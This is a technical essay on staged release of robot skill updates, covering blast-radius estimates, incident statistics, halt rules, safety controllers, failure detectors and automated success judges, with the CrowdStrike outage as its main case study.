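CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, which works out to an average of more than 100,000 a minute. The affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services. Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed, and Microsoft had to publish instructions for fixing them by hand. Ten days after the release, about 99% of the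 usual number of CrowdStrike sensors were online.

A small canary group would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because a computer crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor the kind of notification the rule examined. Most faults are harder to catch. For example, a canary group of 20 robots would probably run the faulty version 14 for several days without an incident.

*Physical AI* treats the weights, image processing, controller settings, firmware and calibration as one release, because a change to any of them can invalidate earlier tests. On that view, a new table of force limits needs its own staged release even if the weights stay the same. Robot operators could easily skip the stages for files like this table or a list of known objects because they seem too minor.

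CrowdStrike has since added canary tests for this content and releases it in successive rings, waiting in each ring to collect data. Customers can also choose when and where to receive it. CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO* reports that a year later the company had also added a way for the sensor to recover when a computer keeps crashing. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) extends staged release to CrowdStrike's competitors by requiring members of Microsoft's programme for security vendors to release updates gradually, through rings, and to monitor the effects.

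### Urgent fixes

Staged release delays urgent repairs. If version 14 had reached all 10,000 robots before anyone noticed its fault, each day of waiting for version 15 would result in about 45 extra incidents. Delay can be worse when the update repairs a security hole, because once the first robots have the new file, an attacker who obtains it can compare it with the old one, find the hole and use it against the robots that are still waiting.

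Often the operator can stop the harm before repairing the skill. Version 13 has already run on the whole fleet, so returning to it, or stopping the skill, is usually less risky than rushing out new weights. CrowdStrike followed this order. It withdrew the faulty file in 78 minutes, and six days later it wrote a software check to prevent such crashes. It planned to make the repaired sensor generally available by August 9, three weeks after the failure.

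This doesn't help if version 13 has the same fault, or if stopping would itself be dangerous, as it might be for a robot that hospital staff rely on to lift patients. The operator then needs a faster release that still limits how many robots a bad repair can reach. Version 15 might run on 20 robots for an hour, on 200 for two hours and on 2,000 for four hours before going to the rest. The first group should still include every gripper revision, and the manifest should still cap each stage.

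The whole fleet could then have the repair after seven working hours. The first hour provides only 20 skill-hours, which is enough to expose a skill that fails immediately, as the CrowdStrike file did. The third stage adds 8,000 skill-hours. A fault as rare as the one in version 14 would probably appear in that time, though on up to 2,000 robots.

The faster path should also be hard to use for anything but urgent repairs. CrowdStrike skipped staged release for some content so that it could respond quickly to new threats, but the July file was a routine update that collected data on possible new attack methods. Delaying it by a day would probably have done little harm. A fleet operator could require a named hazard, a signature from someone outside the team that wrote the repair, and a file that contains no other changes. The permission could expire after three days unless version 15 had completed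 an ordinary soak by then.

Even a repair that only makes the robot more cautious needs to run on just 20 robots for the first hour. For example, lowering the grip force to stop version 14 from crushing bottles might make robots drop them instead.

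## Calculating and limiting the blast radius

Before releasing version 14 to another group of robots, the operator should know roughly how much damage it could do if it is faulty. That estimate must consider more than the number of robots, because one robot lifting a patient is more dangerous than 200 robots folding towels behind a fence. The blast radius therefore has four dimensions, shown here with invented limits for version 14.

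| Dimension | Limit for version 14 | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robots reached | 200 | Serial numbers listed in the manifest |
| Places and people exposed | One warehouse, 30 staff per shift | List of approved sites, fences, shift plans |
| What the skill may do | Grip with up to 15 newtons, move at up to 0.5 m/s, stay above the packing table | A controller that the skill can't change |
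| Time until it stops | One working day | Halt order, expiry date |

Trust decisions can also limit which sites an update can reach. Qin and colleagues propose a separate list of publishers for each site, so that a site in strict mode stays outside the blast radius of any publisher it has never approved.

### Hard caps and expected values

A hard cap is a limit that a faulty skill can't exceed as long as the enforcement works. An expected value is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose one update has a 50% chance of breaking two bottles and another has a 0.1% chance of breaking 1,000. Both break one bottle on average, but only the second could ruin a customer's whole order, which a cap of 20 bottles would prevent.

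*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) calculates an expected value for software agents that repair internet services. Before a repair, a simulation estimates its effect on every service within three links of the one under repair. The blast radius is

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a),

where a is the proposed repair, w(s) is the amount of traffic that service s handles, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the estimated probability that the repair will slow the service down or cause errors in it. The calculation stops at three links because more distant effects made up less than 2% of the damage in a pilot study. A robot operator could replace the services with work cells and the traffic with the number of people nearby. The probabilities would be harder to estimate, since, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues note in *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), physics simulators reproduce contact only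 approximately.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a hard cap. It deals with software agents that delegate tasks to other agents. Every resource, such as a database, has a rating from 0 to 1 for the damage its misuse could cause, and every agent has a ceiling. An agent may use a resource only if

rating ≤ ceiling − budget already used,

and the system updates the used budget before each action. The paper proves that an agent can never reach more than the agent that delegated the task to it. An attacker who takes over one agent is therefore limited to whatever scope and budget remain at that point in the chain. The guarantee still depends on sensible ratings, which people have to assign.

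### How many incidents happen before the skill stops

Suppose the operator halts version 14 after k incidents. These happen whatever the size of the cohort, because they are the evidence for the halt. More incidents follow while the halt takes effect. If n robots each use the skill for h hours a day and keep using it for T days after the trigger, they add nhT skill-hours. At a rate of λ incidents per skill-hour, the expected total is about

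k + λnhT.

For the faulty version in the invented fleet, λ is 1/2,000 and h is 10. The table assumes that one incident triggers the halt (k = 1) and that the robots take one day to stop (T = 1).

| Robots | Average wait for the first incident | Expected incidents during the delay | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 days | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 1 day | 1 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 1 hour | 10 | 11 |
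| 10,000 | 12 minutes | 50 | 51 |

A small cohort prevents nearly all the damage during the delay before the halt, but it can't prevent the incident that reveals the fault. If the operator needed three incidents before halting, the expected total for the 20-robot cohort would be about 3.1. A faster halt can partly make up for a larger cohort. On the full fleet, cutting the delay from a working day to one working hour reduces the expected total from 51 incidents to 6, the same total as for 1,000 robots with a delay of a working day.

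Robots rarely all stop at the same moment, so nT should be the sum of each robot's own delay. Suppose 9,900 robots stop within one working hour and the other 100 are offline and carry on for ten days. The first group adds 990 robot-days of use and the second adds 1,000. The offline robots, 1% of the fleet, would account for about half of the ten incidents expected after the trigger.

The faulty version might also get through the first stage unnoticed. With four days at each stage, it has a 67% chance of causing no incident on the 20 robots, but only about a 1% chance of causing none through the end of the 200-robot stage. The expected total is 1.8 incidents, averaged over the stages at which the release might be halted. But a rule that halts at the first incident would also stop many good releases, so the operator would probably choose a higher threshold.

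### From acceptable harm to cohort size

The same formula can set the size of the next cohort. If the operator is willing to accept B incidents, the largest permissible cohort is

n = (B − k) / (λhT).

Nobody knows λ for a new version, so the operator should use a pessimistic value. If version 14 has run for 800 skill-hours without an incident, its true rate is probably below 3/800, or one incident per 267 skill-hours, at 95% confidence. With B = 5, k = 1, h = 10 and T = 1, the next cohort can have at most 106 robots, so expanding from 20 to 200 would exceed the limit. If the operator could stop every robot within one working hour, the limit would rise to more than 1,000.

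This calculation keeps the expected number of incidents at or below five, but an unlucky release could still cause eight or ten.

### Shared causes and delayed harm

The estimate assumes that incidents arrive independently at a steady rate, that the operator learns of each one immediately, and that all incidents are equally harmful.

Independence is doubtful because every copy of a skill has the same weaknesses. Suppose a supplier delivers thinner bottles to a warehouse where 50 robots run version 14. All 50 might crush a bottle within minutes, before a halt triggered by the first could reach them. If the last incident needed for the halt is one of c incidents that happen together, the expected total rises to about

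k + (c − 1) + λnhT.

With k = 1 and c = 50, that is 50 incidents plus those that occur during the delay. Only a hard cap on the number of robots exposed to the same bottles would have limited the total.

The 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience* shows how equipment faults can cluster. Its 30 recorded incidents came from only 19 separate events, counting incidents that began within two minutes of each other as one event. In one event, a computer ran out of memory and four robots stopped almost together, so those four incidents aren't independent evidence. None of the four robots returned before the run ended. The run's incidents were failures of computers, networks and hardware, so they don't show how often a bad skill would fail on many robots at once.

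Harm can also take time to appear. A robot might grip a glass bottle slightly too hard and cause a hairline crack that leaks a week later in a customer's kitchen. If each incident comes to light L days after it happens, the robots keep causing new ones all that time, and the estimate becomes

k + λnh(L + T).

If the damage takes seven days to discover and stopping the robots takes another day, the expected total is 1.8 incidents for 20 robots and 401 for the whole fleet. The lower figure is optimistic because it assumes that the cohort stays at 20. A four-day soak would end before anyone could report a bottle cracked on the first day, and by the time they did, the skill might be running on 200 robots. The soak should therefore last longer than the longest plausible delay, unless the operator can find the damage sooner, for example by pressure-testing a sample of bottles.

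The rate can also change. Worn finger pads may make a skill more dangerous over several months, and a poisoned skill may cause no incidents until its trigger appears. In that case, the length of the trial and the number of skill-hours provide little information about λ.

### Robots that pass skills to other robots

If robots can copy skills to each other, the size of the first cohort no longer limits the reach. An operator could allow each robot to pass a skill to at most five others and allow at most two onward steps. Starting from one robot, the skill can then reach

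1 + 5 + 25 = 31 robots.

A third step would raise the maximum to 156. The limit applies separately to each starting robot, so a cohort of 20 could spread the skill to up to 620 robots.

The proof in *Bounded Agents* covers a chain of delegation, where each agent receives no more permission than the one before it. It doesn't directly limit the total across branches. If a robot with permission for 30 further copies gives the same permission to five neighbours, together they could make 150. To keep the total at 30, the sender has to divide its permission among them. For example, each neighbour could use one copy for itself and receive permission to pass on five more.

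A dishonest sender could give the same permission to a sixth robot, which would not know about the other five. The permission therefore has to name its recipients or come from a server that keeps count, as with the limit of 200 robots in the manifest. If the sender can choose the recipients freely and nobody checks the total, it could exceed 31.

Without a fixed number of recipients and steps, the operator can estimate the average spread. Let R be the average number of further copies that each copy leads to. The expected total, including the first robot, is

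1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R), if R is below 1.

If each robot offers the skill to four neighbours and each neighbour has a 20% chance of accepting it, R is 0.8 and the expected total is 5 robots. At R = 0.9, it is 10. At R = 1 or above, the sum has no finite value, and the spread may continue until it runs out of compatible robots.

Outbreak sizes vary widely around the average of 5. If the number of further copies follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8, about 45% of faulty skills never leave the first robot, but about one in 40 reaches more than 31 robots. The fixed limits of five recipients and two steps would prevent outbreaks that large.

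Tests on the receiving robots can reduce R. At an R of 1.6 the spread could continue, but tests that stop half of the copies lower R to 0.8. Short tests seldom reveal rare faults, so the operator should not count on this reduction for them.

Malicious code can spread faster than people can respond. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a demonstrated weakness that lets malicious code spread between four-legged robots over Bluetooth. It proposes detecting an infected robot in less than 1/β, where β is the number of successful attacks per unit of time. This amounts to keeping R, the average number of other robots each infected robot infects, below 1.

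The rule is too generous if isolating the robot takes extra time, because the calculation must include both delays. Suppose an infected robot successfully attacks another every 30 seconds. If detection takes 29 seconds and isolation takes another 9, R is 38/30, or about 1.3. If β is the rate for each neighbour, it must also be multiplied by the number of neighbours. The paper proposes a stricter target of at most one further infected robot within 30 seconds, but this is a goal rather than a measured result.

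Blocking file transfers doesn't stop every kind of spread. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on robot teams controlled by language models, in which one compromised robot can spread unsafe actions through ordinary messages.

### Escape through training data

A fault can also spread beyond the cohort through the recordings. Suppose version 14 runs on 20 robots while the fleet collects data for version 15. If the training system uses recordings from the trial immediately, version 15 may learn the faulty grasp before the operator has judged version 14. Rolling back version 14 would then leave the fault in version 15.

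In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, each robot completed an attempt about every four minutes and sent the recording to the training computers once an operator had labelled it. At that rate, 20 robots working 10 hours a day would supply about 12,000 recordings during a four-day soak. The system imitates only the attempts labelled successful, so it should leave out an attempt that crushed a bottle. But a grasp that nearly crushed the bottle would still count as a success, and the system would imitate it.

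Other parts of the learning system may use the same data. *Physical AI* describes a training cycle in which each batch of recordings trains the policy and recalibrates the simulator. If version 14 has damaged a gripper, the simulator may then model the damaged gripper's behaviour as normal. *Physical AI* also describes Sirius-Fleet, in which a program that predicts failures adapts as the policy changes. Bad trial data could cause such a program to miss the fault it should detect.

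Human help can make a recording misleading. If an attendant catches a slipping bottle and sets it down correctly, the attempt succeeds, and training may reinforce the grasp that caused the slip. Luo and colleagues describe a training method, TORL-VLA, that avoids this by giving the policy no credit for a success that followed a human takeover.

The operator can quarantine trial data until the trial is over. That would involve the following steps:

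1. Mark every recording with the robot, the hash of the skill version, and the times when a person intervened.
2. Keep recordings from version 14 in separate storage that engineers can use to investigate faults but that no training program can read. This includes the programs that train simulators and failure detectors.
3. If version 14 passes its trial, review the recordings and release the good ones for training.
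4. If it fails, keep them for diagnosis and for building tests, but don't let a later version imitate them.
5. Add the recordings used for each new version to its lineage, in case a fault comes to light later.

Existing software does parts of this. The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* attaches the policy version to each action it sends to a robot. *RoboLineage* records which policy produced a recording, keeps useful failures in a separate pool, and leaves recordings with unresolved problems out of the main training set. But *RoboLineage* checks recordings one at a time. A recording from version 14 that looks good could enter the training set before the trial ended, so an operator would have to add a rule to hold back all recordings from unapproved versions.

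Quarantine slows learning, though it is hard to estimate by how much. Twenty robots supply 0.2% of the data from a fleet of 10,000, but at the 2,000-robot stage the share is 20%. On the phone-packing task, success rose from 86.7% with 16 training robots to 98.3% with 96, with the same collection time per robot. Holding back data from most of a small fleet could therefore slow learning substantially. The loss may also be greater than the share of data held back, because recordings from version 13 don't include version 14's new mistakes or how to recover from them.

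The main drawback is delay, since good recordings enter training only after the trial. If the system keeps only recent recordings, as the one in *Learning from Fleet Experience* does, some may be out of date by then. A possible compromise is to train an experimental version on the quarantined data immediately but restrict it to the robots allowed to run version 14, so that no descendant could reach more robots than its unapproved parent.

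### Limiting force, speed and workspace

Limits on force, speed and workspace reduce the harm from the first incident, which small cohorts and fast halts don't do. These limits apply from the first second of the trial. Halving an arm's speed, for example, reduces its kinetic energy to a quarter.

Such limits are still necessary when a skill has been trained to be careful. Some training methods keep safety violations below a set average level, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this still permits individual violations. A separate controller can enforce a hard limit by checking every command before it reaches the motors. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "per-robot safety floor" for protection that works without a network. One of their examples is a controller for a humanoid's upper body with adjustable force limits of 5 to 15 newtons, tested on tasks such as hugging a person and helping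 someone stand up.

Fixed limits are simple to check but can be unnecessarily strict. A control barrier function is a rule that tightens as the robot approaches a boundary. It might limit an arm's speed towards a person to 0.5 m/s at half a metre and 0.1 m/s at 10 centimetres. The guarantee that the robot will stay within the boundary depends on an accurate model of the robot and on motors that can slow the arm in time. The controller can also move the boundary. Nguyen and colleagues report that widening the safety zone when the controller was less certain where a person's hand would go reduced one arm's violations of the zone to about a tenth.

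Limits that reduce harm can also stop a robot from doing its task. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the aim, for software agents, as finding the tightest containment in which the agent can still do its task. For a robot, friction partly determines how tight that can be. To lift a 1 kg glass bottle between two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.4, each finger must press with about 12 newtons. If the bottle is wet and the coefficient is 0.2, each finger needs about 25 newtons. A limit of 15 newtons on each finger would protect the glass, but the robot would drop wet bottles.

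The skill and the process that updates it must not be able to change these limits. Luo and colleagues recommend that a separately controlled service keep authority over emergency stops, workspace limits and safety-critical calibration. They also describe how a limit's meaning can change without anyone editing it. A policy's outputs are often scaled numbers, and an update can change the scale. An output of 1.0 might mean 0.5 m/s in version 13 and 0.8 m/s in version 14, so the controller should check the speed in metres per second.

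Even an independent controller can receive the wrong information. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* reports that its safety shield had evaluated its rules at a point the robot never occupied. The paper recommends checking automatically that the position given to the shield matches the position reported by the robot's environment. On a physical arm, the operator could also move the gripper slowly to the edge of the permitted workspace and confirm that it stops there.

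A controller that works well can hide a bad skill. If the controller reduces an excessive grip force 50 times an hour, no bottle breaks and the incident count stays at zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore want logs to distinguish the commands a policy proposed from those the robot carried out. Otherwise the operator might conclude that version 14 is safe and raise the force limit.

### Risk across many updates

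Each update may carry an acceptable risk, but the risks add up. Let V₁ to V_K stand for a serious safety violation during each of K updates, and let δ₁ to δ_K be upper limits on their probabilities. The union bound used by Zhou and colleagues is

Pr(at least one violation) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K.

If each of 50 updates has at most a 0.1% risk, the total risk is at most 5%. This bound is only slightly higher than the total of about 4.9% for independent updates with exactly 0.1% risk each. It also holds when the updates share a cause of failure, such as a bad dataset that affected ten versions in a row.

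The sum has to include every version that ran on a robot because, as Zhou and colleagues note, robots can also cause harm during rejected trials, while recovering from failures, and while returning to a starting position. If 20 more versions failed their trials, each with the same 0.1% limit, the bound rises from 5% to 7%.

Each limit must also remain valid under the conditions in which the robot works. A limit calculated with new finger pads may be wrong after six months of wear, and one calculated with an old model of the robot may not apply after an update. Even if nothing has changed, two or three of the 50 limits could be wrong if each comes from a statistical test at 95% confidence, and the 5% total would no longer be guaranteed.

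A limit of 0.1% per update is also hard to prove. Suppose a version runs on all 10,000 robots for a week, for a total of 700,000 skill-hours. The risk of a serious violation that week stays below 0.1% only if the average rate is below about one violation per 700 million skill-hours. A trial on 20 robots could not measure a rate that low. The operator would need other evidence, such as proof that an independent controller keeps speed and force too low to cause a serious injury.

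More frequent updates require a stricter risk limit for each version. An operator with a yearly risk limit of 5% can allow each version a 0.1% risk if it releases 50 a year, but only about 0.014% if it releases one every day.

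## Evidence that should stop a release

The blast-radius estimates assume that the operator hears about each incident and halts the release after a chosen number of them. The robots therefore have to record the right events, and the operator needs a rule that catches a faulty version 14 early without also halting most good updates.

### What the robots should report

| Record | Example for the grasping skill | Problem if it is missing |
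|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Skill-hours and number of grasps | Nobody can turn incident counts into rates |
| Version | Hashes of the weights and settings in use | Engineers may blame the wrong version |
| Body and site | Gripper revision, age of finger pads, warehouse | A fault on one gripper disappears in the average |
| Failures | Crushed bottle, dropped bottle, aborted grasp | The success rate looks too high |
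| Near misses | A slip that the robot recovered from | The operator has to wait for damage |
| Human interventions | An attendant catches a bottle or presses stop | Rescued attempts count as successes |
| Force and speed violations | Commands that the safety controller had to reduce | The controller hides a bad skill |
| Missing reports | Hours in which a robot sent nothing | A crashed robot looks like a safe one |

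Even a full set of these records leaves gaps. Zhou and colleagues note that a robot observes only partial and noisy traces of what happened, so a bottle that cracks out of the camera's view may never enter the log. The operator should keep the raw recordings from around each failure and near miss so people can check them. *RoboLineage* records camera images and robot data continuously, separately from the models that interpret them, so a model that times out can't interrupt the recording.

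When robots stop reporting, the operator should leave the missing hours out of the exposure and find out what happened to each robot. Suppose 200 robots work a ten-hour day and five send nothing in the second half. The missing 25 skill-hours are about 1% of the day's total, but they may include the day's worst event, because a robot that hits something hard enough can lose its connection.

### Why incident counts mislead

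Over four days, 20 trial robots running version 14 cause one incident, while the 9,980 robots running version 13 cause 20. The trial robots work 800 skill-hours in total and the others about 400,000, so version 14 has one incident per 800 skill-hours and version 13 has about one per 20,000. A single incident is weak evidence, but it suggests that version 14 has the higher incident rate, even though it caused fewer incidents in total.

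The comparison also depends on the unit of exposure. If version 14 makes 80 grasps an hour and version 13 makes 60, version 14 could break more bottles per hour even if both break the same number per grasp. Incidents per grasp better measure how carefully the skill handles bottles, while incidents per hour better measure the danger to someone standing next to the robot.

Task success can also rise while safety gets worse, as when a faster arm finishes more attempts in time but makes people nearby pull their hands away more often. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, propose measuring a safety-regression rate separately from how fast a robot adapts and how much it forgets. They also found that existing self-improving systems have no explicit rule to stop an update from removing a safety-critical ability.

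### How much running time reveals the fault

If incidents arrive independently at a rate of λ per skill-hour, the chance of seeing at least one in t skill-hours is

1 − e^(−λt).

The chance of seeing at least one incident reaches 95% when λt is about 3. The faulty version 14 has one incident per 2,000 skill-hours, so this takes about 6,000 skill-hours, or 30 days with 20 robots and three days with 200. Over the same exposure, a good version with the old rate of one incident per 20,000 skill-hours still has a 26% chance of at least one, so halting at the first incident would stop about a quarter of good updates.

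| Rule | Skill-hours observed | Chance of halting the faulty version | Chance of halting a good version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at the first incident | 6,000 | 95% | 26% |
| Halt at the second | 6,000 | 80% | 4% |
| Halt at the third | 12,600 | 95% | 3% |

An operator who waits for a second incident before stopping a release avoids nearly all false alarms but misses the fault one time in five. To keep both false alarms and missed faults rare, the operator has to observe for about twice as long, or 63 days with 20 robots.

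A trial without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After 6,000 skill-hours with no incidents, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about one per 2,000 hours, the same as the faulty version's rate. Showing by this method that version 14 is no worse than version 13 would take 60,000 skill-hours without an incident, or 300 days with 20 robots. Version 13 itself would have only a 5% chance of running that long without an incident.

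These figures assume the old rate is known and constant. In practice, the operator should estimate it from the matched robots still running version 13.

### Checking every day without extra false alarms

Operators check the data before 30 days have passed, and they should. A rule such as "halt at the second incident within 6,000 skill-hours" works with daily checks because the count can only go up. But if the operator drops the 6,000-hour limit and still halts at the second incident, false alarms become much more common. A good version has a 4% chance of causing two incidents in 6,000 skill-hours but an 80% chance in 60,000, which 2,000 robots accumulate in three days.

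Restarting the count every 6,000 hours helps only partly, because the chance of at least one false halt over ten such blocks is 31%. Ordinary significance tests have a similar problem. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the data are checked once, checking accumulating data ten times at even intervals raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%.

The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score of how much better the data fit a bad rate than an acceptable one. For the grasping skill, the test works as follows.

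1. Choose an acceptable rate λ₀ (one incident per 20,000 skill-hours), an unacceptable rate λ₁ (one per 2,000), and a target of 5% for each kind of error.
2. Start the score at zero.
3. Add ln(λ₁/λ₀), here 2.303, for each incident.
4. Subtract λ₁ − λ₀, here 0.00045, for each skill-hour.
5. If the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), which is 2.944, halt the release.
6. If it falls to −2.944, end the test and let the version go on to the next decision. Otherwise keep collecting data.

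After k incidents in t skill-hours, the score is therefore 2.303k − 0.00045t. The operator can work out the limits before the release and put them in a table.

| Incidents so far | Halt if the latest one came within | End the test after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6,543 skill-hours |
| 1 | – | 11,660 |
| 2 | 3,691 skill-hours | 16,777 |
| 3 | 8,808 | 21,894 |

This rule halts the release if two incidents occur in the first 3,691 hours, but never after only one. The test halts a good version about 2.4% of the time and passes the faulty one about 5% of the time. These error rates are roughly the same as those of the three-incident rule, which needs up to 12,600 hours. On average, the test ends after about 5,000 skill-hours if the version is faulty and 8,300 if it is good.

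The test can either pass or halt a version whose incident rate falls between the two chosen rates, such as one incident per 6,000 hours, and it may take a long time to decide. Running a new test at each of four stages raises the total chance of halting a good version to about 9%. The test also assumes that incidents are independent, which is false when they share a cause, such as one delivery of thin bottles.

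Monitoring under Wald's test also ends once a version passes. An always-valid form of the test omits the lower limit and halts the release if the score reaches ln 20, about 3.0. The chance of a false halt stays at or below 5% however long the test runs. But a long clean period pushes the score far below zero. If a fault first appeared after 20,000 clean hours, detecting it would take more than 17,000 further skill-hours on average. Keeping the score at or above zero avoids this delay, but a rule of that kind will eventually raise a false alarm.

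### Severe events and common ones

If version 14 injures someone, the operator should halt it immediately, whatever its score. The robots go back to version 13 while engineers study the recording. A mistaken halt delays a better skill by a few days, but if the operator waits for a second injury, somebody could lose a hand.

Statistics support the same rule. Suppose version 13 causes one injury per 10 million skill-hours. An equally safe new version would have only a 0.06% chance of causing an injury in its first 6,000 hours, so a single injury is strong evidence that the new version is less safe. The list of events that trigger an immediate halt should be in writing before the release, and might include a robot striking a person, a stop button failing, and an arm moving outside its permitted workspace.

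Common events need a statistical rule because they happen under every version. If robots running version 13 drop a box once every 20 skill-hours, 20 robots will drop about ten a day. Halting at the first drop would block every release. A rule that halts at 30 drops in two days has about a 2% chance of stopping a version with the normal rate and about a 96% chance of stopping one with twice that rate. Frequent minor failures can therefore reveal a change within days, while rarer failures such as crushed bottles take weeks.

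### Detectors that warn during an attempt

Researchers have recently built programs that monitor a learned policy as it runs and raise an alarm when an attempt seems likely to fail. These programs make two kinds of error: false alarms, which flag attempts that would have succeeded, and misses, which are failures they flag too late or not at all.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, describe VLA-TuG, a small neural network that reads the internal signals of a vision-language-action model and gives a failure score at every step. They trained it on the lead-up to failures and left out the aftermath so that it would learn to warn early. They define the false-alarm rate as the share of successful attempts that VLA-TuG flags. An early miss is a failed attempt with no alarm before a person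 would have needed to step in.

Most earlier detectors limit only false alarms. VLA-TuG uses recorded attempts with known outcomes to set an alarm threshold that limits both false alarms and missed failures with a stated confidence. When the tasks resembled those recordings, both limits held in every run for which the method could certify a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for other detectors. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with 0% to 21% for the others, so an operator still can't rely on that limit when the work changes.

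*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) monitors a robot through camera images instead of the policy's internal signals. One part of the monitor judges the current scene, and the other predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its next planned movements. Either part can raise an alarm. In tests on a real two-armed robot, with 40 attempts at each task, balanced accuracy was 0.713 for folding cloth, 0.900 for stacking plates and 0.800 for picking up cubes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would score 0.5. The mean of 0.804 implies that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate averaged about 20%. On simulated tasks absent from the monitor's training, balanced accuracy was 0.677, only slightly above the best competing method.

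A failure detector with error rates of 20% raises many false alarms when most attempts succeed. Suppose 20 robots make 12,000 grasps a day and 2% of them fail. A detector that misses 20% of failures and flags 20% of successes would raise 192 correct alarms and 2,352 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. The detector could still be useful on each robot, for example by slowing the arm until the alarm clears, but the operator shouldn't count its alarms as incidents.

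Comparing alarm rates between versions 13 and 14 seems more promising, but an update can impair the detector as well as the skill. A detector trained on version 13's internal signals may misread those of version 14. Recalibrating it requires examples of success and failure from version 14, which are scarce at the start of a trial. ReAP needs only images and planned movements, so it can be used with a different policy without changes to its design. When Liu and colleagues trained it on one policy and used it on another, balanced accuracy fell from 0.865 to 0.818 in one direction and from 0.770 to 0.676 in the other. The two policies were different models, so the drop between versions of one skill may be smaller.

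Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAFECAST* that a failure detector's thresholds also become unreliable when clutter, lighting, objects or the wording of instructions differ from the recordings used to set them. When they added recordings made under deliberately altered conditions, detection improved for both policies tested in simulation and both tested on a real arm. Detection was still poor for one of the policies on the real arm. The F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but calling every attempt a failure would have scored 0.73.

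### Automated judges of success

Each attempt must also be judged a success or a failure. People can't review 12,000 grasps a day, so robot developers increasingly use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images and video, to judge each attempt from the recording and the instruction.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. Judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depended on whether parts had made contact, no judge scored above 0.60. The test did not include the largest models of 2026, which might do better.

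Five of the judges were specialists trained to detect robot failures. Each scored below the general model it was based on, although two of the differences were negligible. One specialist, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but when tested on 30 failures and 30 successes, it labeled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures. Almost 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored nearly as high on that test.

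The worst mistake in a release decision is to call a failure a success. Navasardyan and colleagues found signs of a bias toward this mistake when they read the reasoning of another leading model, Gemma 4. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma 4's output described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. They caution that they inspected a small share of the errors and that the finding has no statistical support.

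More reasoning did not seem to help, since the model's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the video to the outcome raised Gemini's average score by 2.3 percentage points. A majority vote of the three best judges gained about as much but scored only 0.55 on assembly.

*RoboLineage* suggests that giving the model better-organised evidence can help more. On 500 recordings, a model that only watched the video judged the outcome correctly 78.4% of the time. The full review system gives the model the task's success criteria, notes made during the attempt, and a careful look at the final scene. It was right 96.0% of the time, close to the 97.0% agreement between human reviewers. Without the careful look at the final scene, accuracy fell to 89.0%. These figures come from the system's own developers and cover a smaller set of tasks than *FailBench*, so the two sets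 of results aren't directly comparable.

Small errors by a judge can obscure the evidence in the invented fleet. If the judge reports a crushed bottle in 1% of normal grasps, 20 robots produce about 120 false reports a day, while the faulty skill causes one real incident every ten days. If the judge misses half of the crushed bottles, the operator needs 12,000 skill-hours instead of 6,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. A 6,000-hour trial with no reported incidents then only gives an upper bound of one incident per 1,000 hours.

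For a grasping skill, force sensors and a scale that weighs each packed box would probably be more dependable than another video model. The judges in *FailBench* used only images and instructions, though four of the collections also recorded force or sound. The operator should also have people check a random sample of the attempts the judge passed, plus extra ones with unusual forces or long pauses, because random checks will seldom find a rare incident.

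The same judge should assess both versions. Zhou and colleagues argue that a self-improving system needs an outside judge that it can't read, train on or change. They add that scores from before and after a change to the judge don't measure the same thing. If the operator improves the judge halfway through a release, it should rescore the earlier attempts, or compare versions on a fixed set that both judges have scored.

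### What a clean trial cannot rule out

The classic illustration is *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study of self-driving cars by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

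The same arithmetic applies to robot fleets. Showing that a skill injures someone less than once in 10 million skill-hours takes about 30 million skill-hours without an injury. The full fleet of 10,000 robots would need 300 days to log those hours. A cohort of 20 would need about 400 years, and the operator would have replaced the skill many times by then.

Even a long trial tests a skill only under the conditions that occur during it. Suppose sunlight on a glossy label causes the skill to make errors, and a robot encounters this once per 50,000 skill-hours. Twenty robots have only an 11% chance of encountering it in 30 days, but the full fleet encounters it about twice a day.

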